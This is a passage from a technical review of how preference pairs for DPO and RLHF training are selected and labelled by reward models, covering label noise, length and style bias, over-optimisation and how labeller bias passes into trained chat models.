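| Three rounds with length penalty | 38.1 | – | 22.1 |

At the time, 31.3 was a strong result for an open model of this size. Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 22.9. The nine-point lead over offline DPO isn't due to repetition alone, because offline DPO learns from pairs collected before training, which means the responses and labels differed too.

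The length penalty took 0.001 off the score for each character, so an answer 1,000 characters longer had to score a full point higher before the penalty to rank equally. The penalty cut the average answer length on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, from 656 to 382. The policy's win rate there fell by seven points, while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by about as much. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers. The shorter answers may also have left out something useful.

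Another version of the policy scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the published one, but its results on academic tests dropped significantly. The published policy was chosen after people had evaluated answers to some random prompts.

### Which two responses to pair

The theoretical argument for best-and-worst selection is that the most useful pairs are those whose outcome the existing data leave uncertain. Dong and colleagues couldn't compute this uncertainty for a neural network, so they maximised the difference between the two responses instead. But two responses can differ widely in score even when the outcome is easy to predict. For example, a clear answer almost certainly beats one that repeats the same sentence, and a policy that rarely repeats itself may learn little from the comparison.

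Sampling more responses per prompt tends to widen the margin between the best and worst scores, but it does not always produce a better model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four starting models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, using prompts from UltraFeedback and scores from ArmoRM. For the Llama 3 chat model, the length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other models' results also fluctuated or eventually declined.

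They then kept the number of samples fixed and varied the pair. For each prompt they computed the mean and standard deviation of the scores and picked out seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so with four starting models they trained 84 policies on 200 samples per prompt. They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples for the Llama 3 chat model, with these length-controlled win rates:

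| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4 | – |

Rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean instead of the lowest-scored one added seven points or more. But with the highest-scored response as chosen, any rejected response from the mean down to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well. Results were worse when the rejected response had the very lowest score or the margin was too small. This suggests that the exact position matters less than Xiao and colleagues imply by presenting it as the key to good results. Every pair in the table still beat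 no preference training, which scored 23.8%.

It is less clear why using the lowest-scored response hurts. Best-and-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which suggests overfitting. Xiao and colleagues also argue mathematically that extreme scores saturate the DPO loss, but this explanation is weak because DPO uses only the label and the policy's own probabilities, not the reward model's scores. More simply, the worst of 400 responses may often be broken in some obvious way, like H, so the policy learns to avoid a fault it hardly ever has. The highest-scored of the 400 is more likely to be a response that the reward model overrates.

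Their practical rule is to label the highest-scored of all the responses as chosen and the lowest-scored of five random ones as rejected. For the answers about the sky, this would reject H five times in eight. The rest of the time it would reject a more ordinary failure, usually G. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. On a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but judging by the table, the difference should hardly matter.

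The gain from extra samples is modest. With 400 samples and a better choice of rejected response, the Llama 3 policy reached 49.1%, four points more than with five samples and best-and-worst selection. An earlier paper had reported 48.2% for five samples with the same training method, which would make the gain about one point. Most developers can sample five responses and take the best and the worst, because a gain of one to four points doesn't justify sampling 80 times as many.

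*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that a moderate margin works best. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model marked each response from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained policies on pairs with different gaps between the marks. Gaps of 2 or 3 gave an average result 1.3 points higher than gaps of 1, and 5.4 points higher than gaps of 4 or more. The chosen response's own mark mattered more than the gap. When gaps were similar, policies trained on pairs whose chosen response was marked 8 or higher did 9.4 points better than those trained on pairs whose chosen response was marked 6 or lower. A developer can't directly copy that threshold with a reward model trained on comparisons, because the zero point of its scores differs from prompt to prompt.

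Pairs whose responses come from different models can also cause problems. He et al. mixed the policy's own responses with those of other models. The best results, an average of 29.4 over three benchmarks, came from pairs with one response from the policy and one from another model, where either could be the chosen one. The average fell to 23.4 when the policy had written every chosen response and to 15.9 when it had written every rejected one. They suspect that the policy then learns to tell the sources apart by superficial patterns instead of learning what makes an answer good. If all the rejected responses are its own, training also keeps making its own way of writing less probable.

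### How recent open models label their data

*Apertus* (2025), which presents two Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, labelled most of its preference data with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. For each of about 380,000 prompts, it collected 11 responses from five other models and 10 from its own policy, roughly eight million in total. It kept two responses per prompt, one that scored higher than all ten of the policy's own responses and one that scored below the 20th percentile of those ten. In preliminary experiments, the exact choice made little difference, though responses near the extremes worked slightly better. This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' results, since the extremes of such a small sample are much milder than those of a sample of 400.

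Under this rule the chosen response always comes from another model, which is close to the arrangement that did badly for He and colleagues. However, *Apertus* mainly used QRPO (quantile reward policy optimisation), which trains on each response separately. A response's reward is the share of the policy's ten responses that score no higher than it. A response that scores higher than nine of the ten gets 0.9, regardless of the arbitrary constant added to that prompt's scores. This keeps more of the score's information than a binary label does, though it still ignores the size of the gaps between scores. QRPO and DPO gave similar results for the smaller model, and QRPO did better for the larger one.

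The Apertus developers used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of the reward model for another 73,000 prompts on politically or morally controversial subjects, because they thought the reward model's training data would not reflect Swiss values. The Qwen model scored each response from 1 to 9 for how well it followed an 11-article charter, then compared the five best responses in pairs.

For Bilibili's Index SLM, Li and colleagues also divided the work by subject. They used an in-house reward model only for writing tasks, where no single answer is correct. For instructions with explicit constraints, such as a length limit, people built and labelled the pairs. The writing, constraint and safety data together came to more than 100,000 pairs.

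Best-and-worst selection is still used, sometimes with a length check. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a research pipeline that pairs the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored, then drops the pair if their lengths differ by more than 100 words. This filter removes the pairs that would most strongly teach a length preference, but the remaining pairs can still teach a smaller preference for longer answers.

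Mistral's pipeline samples only two responses per prompt, so there is no need to choose which responses to pair. Any response that falls into an endless loop automatically loses, regardless of its reward model score. For the reasoning versions of Ministral 3, the developers removed the reasoning before scoring, so the labels depend only on the final answer.

Some pipelines use no scores. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) took one response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. Some of these labels must be wrong, but policies trained on them performed about as well as policies trained on GPT-4o's labels, except on AlpacaEval 2. The hypothesis is that a reliable difference in quality between the two responses matters more than how good either is. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies this idea to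 a large open model. Its developers had completions that no longer improved the model through ordinary training, but became useful again when paired with much worse ones.

Results from He and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their pairs worked best when the chosen response was good in absolute terms. Both findings may hold in their own settings. A language model's scores could be least reliable for poor answers, in which case low-scoring pairs would contain more wrong labels. The gap between a larger and a smaller model, however, doesn't depend on scores.

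### Choosing which prompts to label

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of prompts as a separate decision from the choice of responses. The distinction matters mostly because of the time involved. Chen and colleagues timed each step of repeated DPO with two responses per prompt, and found that generating the responses took 71.8% of the time, training 28.1% and scoring only 0.1%. Skipping prompts therefore saves a lot of time, while using a larger reward model would add little.

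Chen and colleagues save time by generating new responses only for the prompts whose old responses scored lowest and reusing the old responses for the rest. In one round, the lower-scoring half of the prompts accounted for 68.6% of the rise in score. Some of that rise would occur without learning, because a response that scores low by chance is usually followed by a better one. Ranking prompts by raw score also fails to separate hard prompts from those whose scores merely include a low prompt-specific constant. Still, regenerating 50% to 70% of the responses gave policies about as good as regenerating all of them, and made training 1.27 to 1.56 times faster.

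He and colleagues instead select prompts on which different models get similar scores, because the responses then differ only subtly. These prompts gave a result 4.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than prompts where the scores varied widely.

The methods above need at least one set of scored responses before they can select anything. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues choose most prompts before generating responses. They estimate how strongly a prompt's pair would change the current policy, and generate responses only where they expect a large change. This cut total computation to about a third on three models without making the results worse. The method may also favour pairs with wrong labels, because these can change the policy strongly too.

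### Filtering, relabelling and supervised training

The same scores can also be used to shrink an existing dataset, commonly by keeping only the pairs with the widest margins. This reduces training time, but all the responses must still be generated. Zhang and colleagues report that such filters can noticeably hurt performance, because the policy learns little from a wide-margin pair if it already strongly prefers the chosen response.

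A reward model can also relabel the pairs it was trained on, without any new responses. The model can't contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs did, but relabelling may still help. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* tests this with a simulated annotator, so the true preferences are known. Repeated DPO beat offline DPO even though its reward model had learned from the same original pairs. The reward model's preferences between newly sampled responses were also more accurate than those implied by the DPO-trained policy's probabilities. Fresh responses probably explain part of the advantage, but some of it seems to come from having a separate model learn the preferences first.

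The paper's own method therefore trains a reward model on the old pairs and mixes the model's predicted preference probability with the original label. If an annotator chose the first response (a label of 1) and the reward model gives that response a probability of 0.6, mixing the two equally gives a new label of 0.8. DPO with these labels performed about as well as repeated DPO and took about 42% less training time.

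Scores can also be used to select responses for supervised training. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers sample several responses to each prompt and train the policy to reproduce the highest-scored one, as they would with an answer written by a person. Meta combined this method with reinforcement learning for Llama 2. In the example, the policy would train only on answer A. The loss would not directly discourage the repetition in H, but developers would no longer have to choose a rejected response.

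## How a scoring error becomes a labelling error

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The first opens with "Sure!", puts its key phrases in bold and credits a special "autumn hormone", which does not exist. The second explains in two plain sentences that the green pigment fades and other pigments become visible. FsfairX, the scalar reward model that Dong and colleagues used for labelling, scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one.

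The false answer scores higher by 0.0156, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 50.4% chance of being preferred. In a preference pair, it becomes the chosen response and counts as a full win. Rounding may have determined which answer scored higher, because the two scores, both near 3, are neighbouring values in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which many models run. When Shinoda and colleagues suppressed the neurons most closely tied to style, the correct answer scored higher by 0.0625. That gives it only a 51.6% chance of being preferred, but it reverses the label.

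### How often an error reverses a pair

A scoring error changes a label only if it changes which response scores higher. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treat each score as the response's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. If the error has standard deviation $\delta$, the difference between two errors has variance $2\delta^2$. Any average error that both scores share cancels out. For a true quality gap $g$, the chance that the worse response scores higher is therefore

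$$
P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{\delta\sqrt{2}}\right)
$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. With $\delta$ at 1, a true gap of 1 gives $\Phi(-0.71)$, or 24%.

| True gap | Flips, $\delta$ = 0.5 | Flips, $\delta$ = 1 | Flips, $\delta$ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 24% | 36% | 43% |
| 1 | 8% | 24% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 8% | 24% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 2% | 14% |

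Whether an error of 1 is large depends on how much the responses differ in quality. To get 25% of labels wrong, Gao, Alon and Metzler had to add errors with a standard deviation of 2.15 on pairs of Reddit summaries, but only 1.25 on pairs of chat responses. If quality and error are both normally distributed and have the same variance, exactly a quarter of random pairs get the wrong label.

Wrong labels of this kind tend to have small margins. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a similar case, in which a candidate is worse than its rival by 1 and the error in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 1. When the candidate wins anyway, the error favours it by 1.53 on average, so its measured lead averages only about 0.5.

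### Why the highest-scored response is usually overrated

The response with the highest score in a group is probably good, but it is probably also one whose error happened to be positive. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for it. If quality and error are normal and independent, with variances $V_q$ and $V_e$, and the error averages zero, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

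$$
\text{mean quality} + (s - \text{mean score}) \times \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e}
$$

When quality and error have equal variance, half of any lead in score is error, on average. If both variances are 1, the highest-scored of 16 responses scores about 2.5 above the mean, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. A perfect labeller would pick a response about 1.77 better than average, so the reward model gets about 70% of the possible gain. The lowest-scored response is underrated by 1.25 on average, so the scores of the two responses differ by about 5 when the true gap is about 2.5.

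Under these assumptions, best-and-worst selection still reduces the share of pairs with wrong labels, from 25% for two random responses to roughly 8% for the best and worst of five and about 1% for the best and worst of 16.

These figures assume a bell curve. Suppose instead that one response in a hundred has a quirk that raises its score by far more than quality ever does. Five samples would include such a response 5% of the time, 16 samples 15% and 200 samples 87%, and it would become the chosen response whenever it appeared. This may partly explain why best-and-worst selection brought Xiao and colleagues no steady improvement, and sometimes a decline, as they went from 5 to 200 samples per prompt. They modelled the scores with a bell curve, but say that real scores are often skewed or clustered.

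### Over-optimisation

If independent normal error were the only problem, true quality would keep rising with the score, but more slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested whether it does. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then selected responses, or trained policies, to get the highest score from these smaller models. As they optimised harder, the true score first rose and then fell, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

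For picking the best of $n$ responses, they found that the true score followed

$$
R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}
$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection moves the responses away from what the policy normally writes, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the decline. The formula was chosen using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

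Selection for labelling is fairly mild by this measure. The value of $d$ is 0.9 for the best of five responses, 1.4 for the best of 16 and 2.2 for the best of 400. Training can take a policy much further from where it began.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stopped helping.

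Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates under DPO and similar methods also rise and then fall as the policy moves away from its reference model. These win rates follow the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for reinforcement learning. A correction for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

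Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much more optimisation a reward model can withstand when it is trained on more data. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each trained model, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, at which the true score peaked. This number rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%. The exact formula is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest model almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Growth in proportion to the data fitted far worse, with an R² of 0.571, so extra comparisons clearly bring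 diminishing returns.

### Random and systematic error

*Random error* is unrelated to any feature of the response. It can still be the same on every run, because a scalar reward model normally gives the same text the same score. *Systematic error* varies with a feature of the response. The best-known kind is *length bias*, the tendency to score longer responses higher whether or not the extra length makes them better.

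Length bias can come from sensible annotations. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out, informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can use length to predict what annotators prefer. But a policy can make its answers longer without adding information.

Shinoda and colleagues measured the bias by dividing the pairs in RewardBench according to which response was longer. FsfairX was right on 95.1% of pairs where the better response was longer and 77.9% where it was shorter. The gap was similar when they divided the pairs by number of paragraphs (93.2% against 75.6%) or exclamation marks (90.8% against 71.1%). These three biases probably overlap, since long answers usually have more paragraphs.

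A reward model's bias can show up on one test but not another. GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model in the same experiments, was about equally accurate on RewardBench whether the better or the worse response was longer. On RM-Bench, it was right on 86.7% of the easy pairs, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, but on only 45.7% of the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. FsfairX was right on 88.4% of the easy pairs and 49.8% of the hard ones.

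The difference between random and systematic error matters most after selection. Suppose the error in the example with 16 responses came entirely from length. About 1% of the labels would be wrong, as before, but the chosen response would on average be 2.5 standard deviations longer than the rejected one as well as 2.5 standard deviations better. Random error favours something different on each prompt, so the policy has nothing consistent to learn from it, whereas length bias favours longer responses on every prompt, so the policy can learn length as easily as quality even though nearly all the labels are correct.

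### What flipped labels do to training

For labels that are wrong, the effect on DPO can be calculated. Let $\eta$ be the share of people who truly prefer the first response and $\varepsilon$ the share of labels that flip at random. The share of labels that favour the first response is then

$$
q = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon\,(1 - \eta)
$$

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's own margin, the quantity $z$ inside $\sigma$ in the loss, is

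$$
z^* = \log \frac{q}{1 - q}
$$

If 90% of people prefer the first response and no labels flip, the margin is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If 20% of the labels flip, the share of labels favouring the first response, $q$, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the margin falls to 1.05. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for the score gaps of a reward model trained on such labels.

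The calculation is idealised, since a policy that memorises individual labels will not settle at this margin.

Random flips weaken the preference shown in the labels but do not reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels flip. In the example, the majority shrinks from 40 points above an even split to 24, and detecting it with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many pairs as it would without flips. With 45% flips, the majority shrinks to four points above an even split, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many pairs. Aouad and colleagues tested a slightly different kind of random noise by drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always favouring the higher score, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The peak true score still rose with more comparisons in much the same way, although the formula fitted less closely.

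Flipped labels shrink the margin most when the true preference is strong. With 20% of labels flipped, the margin for a true preference of 99% falls from 4.60 to 1.35, while the margin for a preference of 60% falls only from 0.41 to 0.24. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem as a distorted sample. A label that should appear 1% of the time appears 20.6% of the time, so its weight in training is about 21 times too large.

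Systematic errors change what the policy learns. In the table, people prefer the better response 90% of the time in every pair, and the better response is longer in half the pairs. The last row uses FsfairX's error rates on RewardBench.

| Labelling errors | Flips when the better response is longer | Flips when it is shorter | Learned margin, longer | Learned margin, shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
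| None | 0% | 0% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Random | 20% | 20% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Length bias | 0% | 40% | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| Stronger length bias | 0% | 60% | 2.20 | −0.32 |
| FsfairX's error rates | 4.9% | 22.1% | 1.82 | 0.96 |

In both the second and third rows, 20% of the labels are wrong. With random errors, the policy learns a weaker preference for better responses. With length bias, it can match the two different margins only if its preference depends on length. In the fourth row, it learns to prefer the worse response whenever that response is longer, and more data of the same kind would make this wrong preference more certain.

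For classification, where a model picks one of several options, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates that random errors in 3.5% of the training labels lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while the same share of errors that swap easily confused options lowers it by 1.3 points. Errors of the second kind seem more realistic. When an independent labeller disagreed with the reference answer to a multiple-choice question, it picked the option expected to be confused with that answer in 18 of 33 cases, about twice the chance rate.

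Gao, Alon and Metzler found that three types of noise were about equally harmful at the same rate: labels flipped at a fixed rate, flips drawn from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and flips caused by normally distributed scoring errors. But none of these depends on a feature such as response length.

### When the flip rate depends on the pair

Methods for learning from noisy preferences commonly assume that every label flips with the same probability, whatever the prompt and responses. *ROPO* (2024) adopts this as the standard assumption and adds that preference data doesn't need separate flip rates for the two labels, because swapping the responses also swaps the labels.

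Even independent normal errors break this assumption, since they flip 24% of pairs with a true gap of 1 but only 2% of pairs with a gap of 3. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, also makes flips more likely when the two are close, and calls this more realistic. Flips of this kind are fairly harmless because the better response still wins more than half the time on average, however close the two responses are.

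Label flips are worse when their rate depends on the responses, because the rate can then exceed 50% for some kinds of pair. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, note that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, and that language models used as judges often favour wordy answers with false claims. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call the assumption of a fixed rate "ungrounded". They estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to the policy, and the policy's margin.

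A loss function that corrects for a fixed flip rate can therefore give wrong estimates even if the rate is right on average. With a flip rate of 20%, the correction estimates the true preference as $(q - 0.2)/0.6$. For the third row of the table, this gives 63% when the better response is shorter and an impossible 117% when it is longer. The true value is 90% in both cases.

### How many labels are wrong

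Gao, Alon and Metzler put the usual share of wrong labels at 20% to 40%. Wang and colleagues still cite that range in 2026, although it is based on measurements from 2023 or earlier. *DualEval* (2026) reports newer measurements from comparing two reward models with human choices on 891 pairs.

| Source | Labeller | Test | Disagreement with the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Crowdworkers | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
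| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Prompted language models | Reddit summaries | 22% |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Prompted language models | Anthropic's dialogue data | 28–30% |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Reward models | WebGPT (answers based on web searches) | 35% |
| *DualEval* | Proprietary reward model | Mathematics | 13% |
| *DualEval* | Proprietary reward model | Coding | 26% |
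| *DualEval* | Public reward model | Mathematics | 29% |
| *DualEval* | Public reward model | Coding | 43% |

These figures are rates of disagreement with a reference label, which may itself be wrong. Two annotators who agree on 73% of pairs are each wrong about 16% of the time, if they make mistakes equally often and independently. A reward model that agrees with them on 73% of pairs would then also be wrong about 16% of the time, not 27%. But mistakes are often not independent. If a reward model has learned the annotators' bias toward long answers, it will make the same mistakes they do, and the disagreement rate will not include those mistakes.

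Using another reward model as the reference has the same problem. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model from Skywork's newer series agreed with ArmoRM's labels only 71% of the time. ArmoRM does much worse than that series on RM-Bench, so many of the disagreements may be ArmoRM's errors.

Pan and colleagues estimated noise without a second set of labels by running Cleanlab, a program that flags labels as likely to be wrong when a model's predictions contradict them, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP (Stanford Human Preferences). These figures are not reliable measures of the share of wrong labels, because a dataset full of near ties will get many flags if nobody could predict its labels well, and one with a consistent bias may get few if a model can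 learn to predict the bias. UltraFeedback's low figure may reflect GPT-4's consistency as much as its accuracy.

The noise rate also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares groups of annotators on the same pairs and finds large disagreement on individual items. Its main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. Few other datasets allow this kind of comparison. In PRISM, only one participant judged each conversation, and HelpSteer2's developers published combined marks without recording who gave them.

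## What trained models inherit from the reward model that labelled their data

Wrong labels matter only if they change the policy trained on them. Researchers can measure the effect by keeping the prompts and responses fixed, having different reward models pick the pairs, and training a fresh copy of the policy on each set of labels. The copies then differ only because of the labels and the randomness of training. Shinoda and colleagues, who showed that FsfairX scored a false answer about autumn leaves above a correct one, published a detailed experiment of this kind in April 2026.

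### One set of answers, three labellers

The experiment used five answers to each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) had sampled these answers from two chat models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, for *SimPO*, a paper on a variant of DPO. Three scalar reward models scored the answers: GRM (2 billion parameters), FsfairX (7 billion) and INF-ORM (70 billion). For each reward model, the highest- and lowest-scored answers to a prompt formed a preference pair. Each chat model then trained with DPO on its own answers for one pass over the data, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

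The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Lengths are in characters.

| Labeller | Llama, length | Llama, plain win rate | Llama, length-controlled | Gemma, length | Gemma, plain win rate | Gemma, length-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 1,968 | 32.1 | 26.1 | 1,507 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
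| GRM, 2B | 2,193 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 1,779 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| FsfairX, 7B | 2,368 | 49.7 | 37.8 | 1,931 | 58.6 | 55.3 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 2,201 | 49.6 | 40.6 | 1,919 | 61.5 | 59.0 |

Training on labels from any of the three made both policies much better by this measure and made their answers longer. FsfairX's labels lengthened Llama's answers by 20% and Gemma's by 28%. About a third of Llama's gain from FsfairX's labels disappears when AlpacaEval adjusts for length.

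The labels explain part of this. The chosen answer was the longer one in 63% of FsfairX's pairs, 55% of GRM's and 51% of INF-ORM's. (The paper gives one figure per labeller, not one per policy.) But training on INF-ORM's labels still lengthened Llama's answers by 12% and Gemma's by 27%. These shares of pairs don't measure how much longer the chosen answers were, so INF-ORM may pick much longer answers when it does pick longer ones. DPO itself is another possible cause because, as Meng and colleagues note, its updates don't adjust for length, so a response with more tokens has a larger effect on the policy.

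Exclamation marks follow the labellers' preferences more closely. Excluding ties, the chosen answer had more of them in 68% of GRM's pairs, 65% of INF-ORM's and 52% of FsfairX's. Gemma averaged 0.42 per answer on MT-Bench before training, and afterwards 0.50 with GRM's labels, 0.39 with INF-ORM's and 0.24 with FsfairX's. These averages are so small that a few answers with many exclamation marks could account for the differences.

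All three labellers chose the answer with more bold text about two-thirds of the time, and Gemma used more bold text after training on their labels. With FsfairX's and INF-ORM's labels, the increase was mostly because Gemma's answers were longer. Relative to length, bold text increased by only 3% and 6%, compared with 23% for GRM's labels.

### How a slight bias can grow in training

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out which policy would make the DPO loss as small as possible. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent of each other, it is

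$$
p^*(y) \propto q(y) \left(\frac{w(y)}{l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}
$$

Here $q(y)$ is the reference model's probability of producing response $y$, and $w(y)$ and $l(y)$ are the probabilities of $y$ among the chosen and rejected responses, respectively. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so small differences between the chosen and rejected responses become large.

Suppose bold text appears in half of the reference model's answers, 55% of the chosen responses and 45% of the rejected ones, and the answers are otherwise alike. The ratio $w/l$ is 0.55/0.45 for answers with bold text and 0.45/0.55 for answers without it. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.494, and 1.494 to the tenth power is about 55. The odds of using bold text therefore rise from even to 55 to 1, so the policy with the lowest loss uses it in 98% of its answers.

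Real policies stop far short of this because developers usually train for only one or two passes at a low learning rate. The training settings, as well as the labels, therefore affect how much of a labeller's bias a policy picks up.

### Correcting the labeller

Shinoda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three corrections to the smaller reward models. These included Dong and colleagues' length penalty and a method that estimates how much of each score is due to length and subtracts it.

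One method changes the reward model's internal activity. It uses 500 examples from RewardBench to find neurons whose activity on the final token rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt's wording. When the model scores an answer, the method fixes these neurons at their median activity, so the features can no longer affect the score through them. This involved 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX, mostly in the early layers.

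| Labeller | Llama, length | Llama, plain win rate | Llama, length-controlled | Gemma, length | Gemma, plain win rate | Gemma, length-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRM, length penalty | 1,571 | 40.2 | 44.5 | 1,400 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| GRM, estimated length effect removed | 2,119 | 47.6 | 39.8 | 1,659 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| GRM, neurons suppressed | 2,201 | 50.1 | 41.9 | 1,739 | 56.6 | 59.2 |
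| FsfairX, length penalty | 1,881 | 46.9 | 44.0 | 1,611 | 54.6 | 61.0 |
| FsfairX, estimated length effect removed | 1,929 | 47.1 | 43.1 | 1,522 | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| FsfairX, neurons suppressed | 2,345 | 51.2 | 39.5 | 1,923 | 60.5 | 57.8 |

The length penalty overcorrected GRM. The chosen answer was now the longer one in only 26% of pairs, and Llama's answers became 20% shorter than before training. Llama's length-controlled win rate rose by seven points, but its plain win rate fell by seven. Gemma's use of exclamation marks also rose, from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer. The penalty had a milder effect on FsfairX, the reward model for which Dong and colleagues had chosen it. GRM's scores may lie closer together, which would make the same penalty have a larger effect.

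With the penalty, FsfairX chose the longer answer in 41% of pairs, yet Gemma's answers became slightly longer than before training. This is more evidence that labels aren't the only cause of longer answers.

Suppressing neurons hardly changed answer length. With GRM's labels, it raised Llama's length-controlled win rate by 4.4 points and its plain win rate by 2.7, but Gemma's results barely changed. With FsfairX's labels, it raised both win rates by about two points for Llama and Gemma.

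Shinoda and colleagues attribute these gains to less biased labels. That is plausible for GRM, which after the change chose longer answers in 52% of pairs, down from 55%, and answers with exclamation marks in 62%, down from 68%. The explanation doesn't fit FsfairX, which still chose the longer answer in 63% of pairs and chose bold text slightly more often than before. The FsfairX gains are also close to the size of the noise, since Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the win rates of similar Llama policies.

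### Benchmark accuracy and usefulness

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still produce a mediocre policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this the "proxy gap". In Shinoda and colleagues' experiment, INF-ORM was right on 96.6% of RewardBench pairs, GRM on 89.0% and FsfairX on 86.7%. INF-ORM also had the highest accuracy on RM-Bench. But four of the six corrected labellers gave Llama a higher length-controlled win rate than INF-ORM did, and five of the six did so for Gemma. The researchers conclude that average accuracy was not correlated with the trained policy's quality.

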